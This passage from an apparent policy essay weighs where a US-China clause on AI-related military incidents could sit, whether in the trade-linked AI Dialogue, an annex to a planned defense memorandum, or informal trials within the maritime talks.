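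The new AI Dialogue has the leaders' support, and its channel is the obvious one for incidents that begin in a company's test. But its link to the trade consultations makes it weaker for military use. A tariff dispute could interrupt the talks, as the Taiwan dispute interrupted the maritime ones, and treasury officials are not qualified to judge whether a frigate's radio failed because of jamming.

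The clause would fit best in the planned military memorandum, because that document would bind the officials who control the ships, drones and logs. It may bind them only politically, since the two defense ministries' earlier memoranda are political commitments and not treaties. In 2014 the ministries agreed on rules of behavior for encounters at sea, and a year later they added an annex on encounters in the air. An AI annex could likewise be added after the main memorandum, so that arguments about AI would not delay the rest.

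If the memorandum stalls, officers in the maritime talks could try out the form on a few past encounters, without an AI label or publicity, and would soon find out whether both sides gave the same event the same grade. The trial would cover only the sea and the air above it, but American and Chinese forces meet there most often. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. For either an annex or a trial, they would need to do little more than instruct their defense ministries.
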